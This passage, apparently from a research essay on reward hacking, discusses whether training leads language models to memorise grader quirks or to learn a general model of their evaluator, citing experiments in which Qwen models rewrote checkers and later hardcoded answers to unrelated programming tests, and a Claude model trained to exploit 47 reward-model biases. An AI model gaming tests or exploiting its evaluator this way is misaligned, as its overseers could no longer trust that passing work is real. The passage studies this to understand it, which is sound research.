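That rule could still be a memorized list of graders and their tastes. The list gets longer with every new grader, whereas a general method for inferring what a grader wants only has to be learned once. If each entry takes 200 bits and the general method takes 5,000, the list takes fewer bits until there are 25 graders with different tastes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a policy might go from one habit to many separate responses, and only then to an evaluator model.

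Adding evaluators with the same blind spots, like Yue and Vance's five judges, would do none of this, because a heuristic they all reward persists no matter how many there are.

Some evidence supports the toy model's assumption that exploiting one environment changes behaviour in others. The Qwen models that learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment later hardcoded answers to unrelated programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. In training, the models had cheated by rewriting a checker or a puzzle, so hardcoding answers shows that more than a single habit carried over. They may have learned a general tendency to submit whatever passes, with or without a representation of the grader.

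Marks and colleagues trained their Claude model to exploit 47 different biases, but they did not repeat the training with five biases or with one. Those runs would take fairly few resources and would show whether the variety of biases led Claude to use a model of its evaluator.

| Quantity increased | Predicted effect on surface heuristics | Predicted effect on evaluator modelling | Strength of evidence |
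|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models need fewer counterexamples to give them up | Becomes cheaper to learn and more common at the start of training | Good for grammatical rules; indirect for evaluators |
| Model size | No reliable decrease | Ability probably grows; use may not | Mixed, with large differences between families and tests |
| Optimization and feedback | More optimization amplifies them while they earn reward; more feedback can favour better rules | Grows if it earns reward that habits miss | Good for exploits in general; one run, o3, for evaluator modelling |
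| Variety of tasks and evaluators | Weakens those on which evaluators disagree; spares those they share | Favours one general model over many separate responses | Theory and toy models; no direct test |
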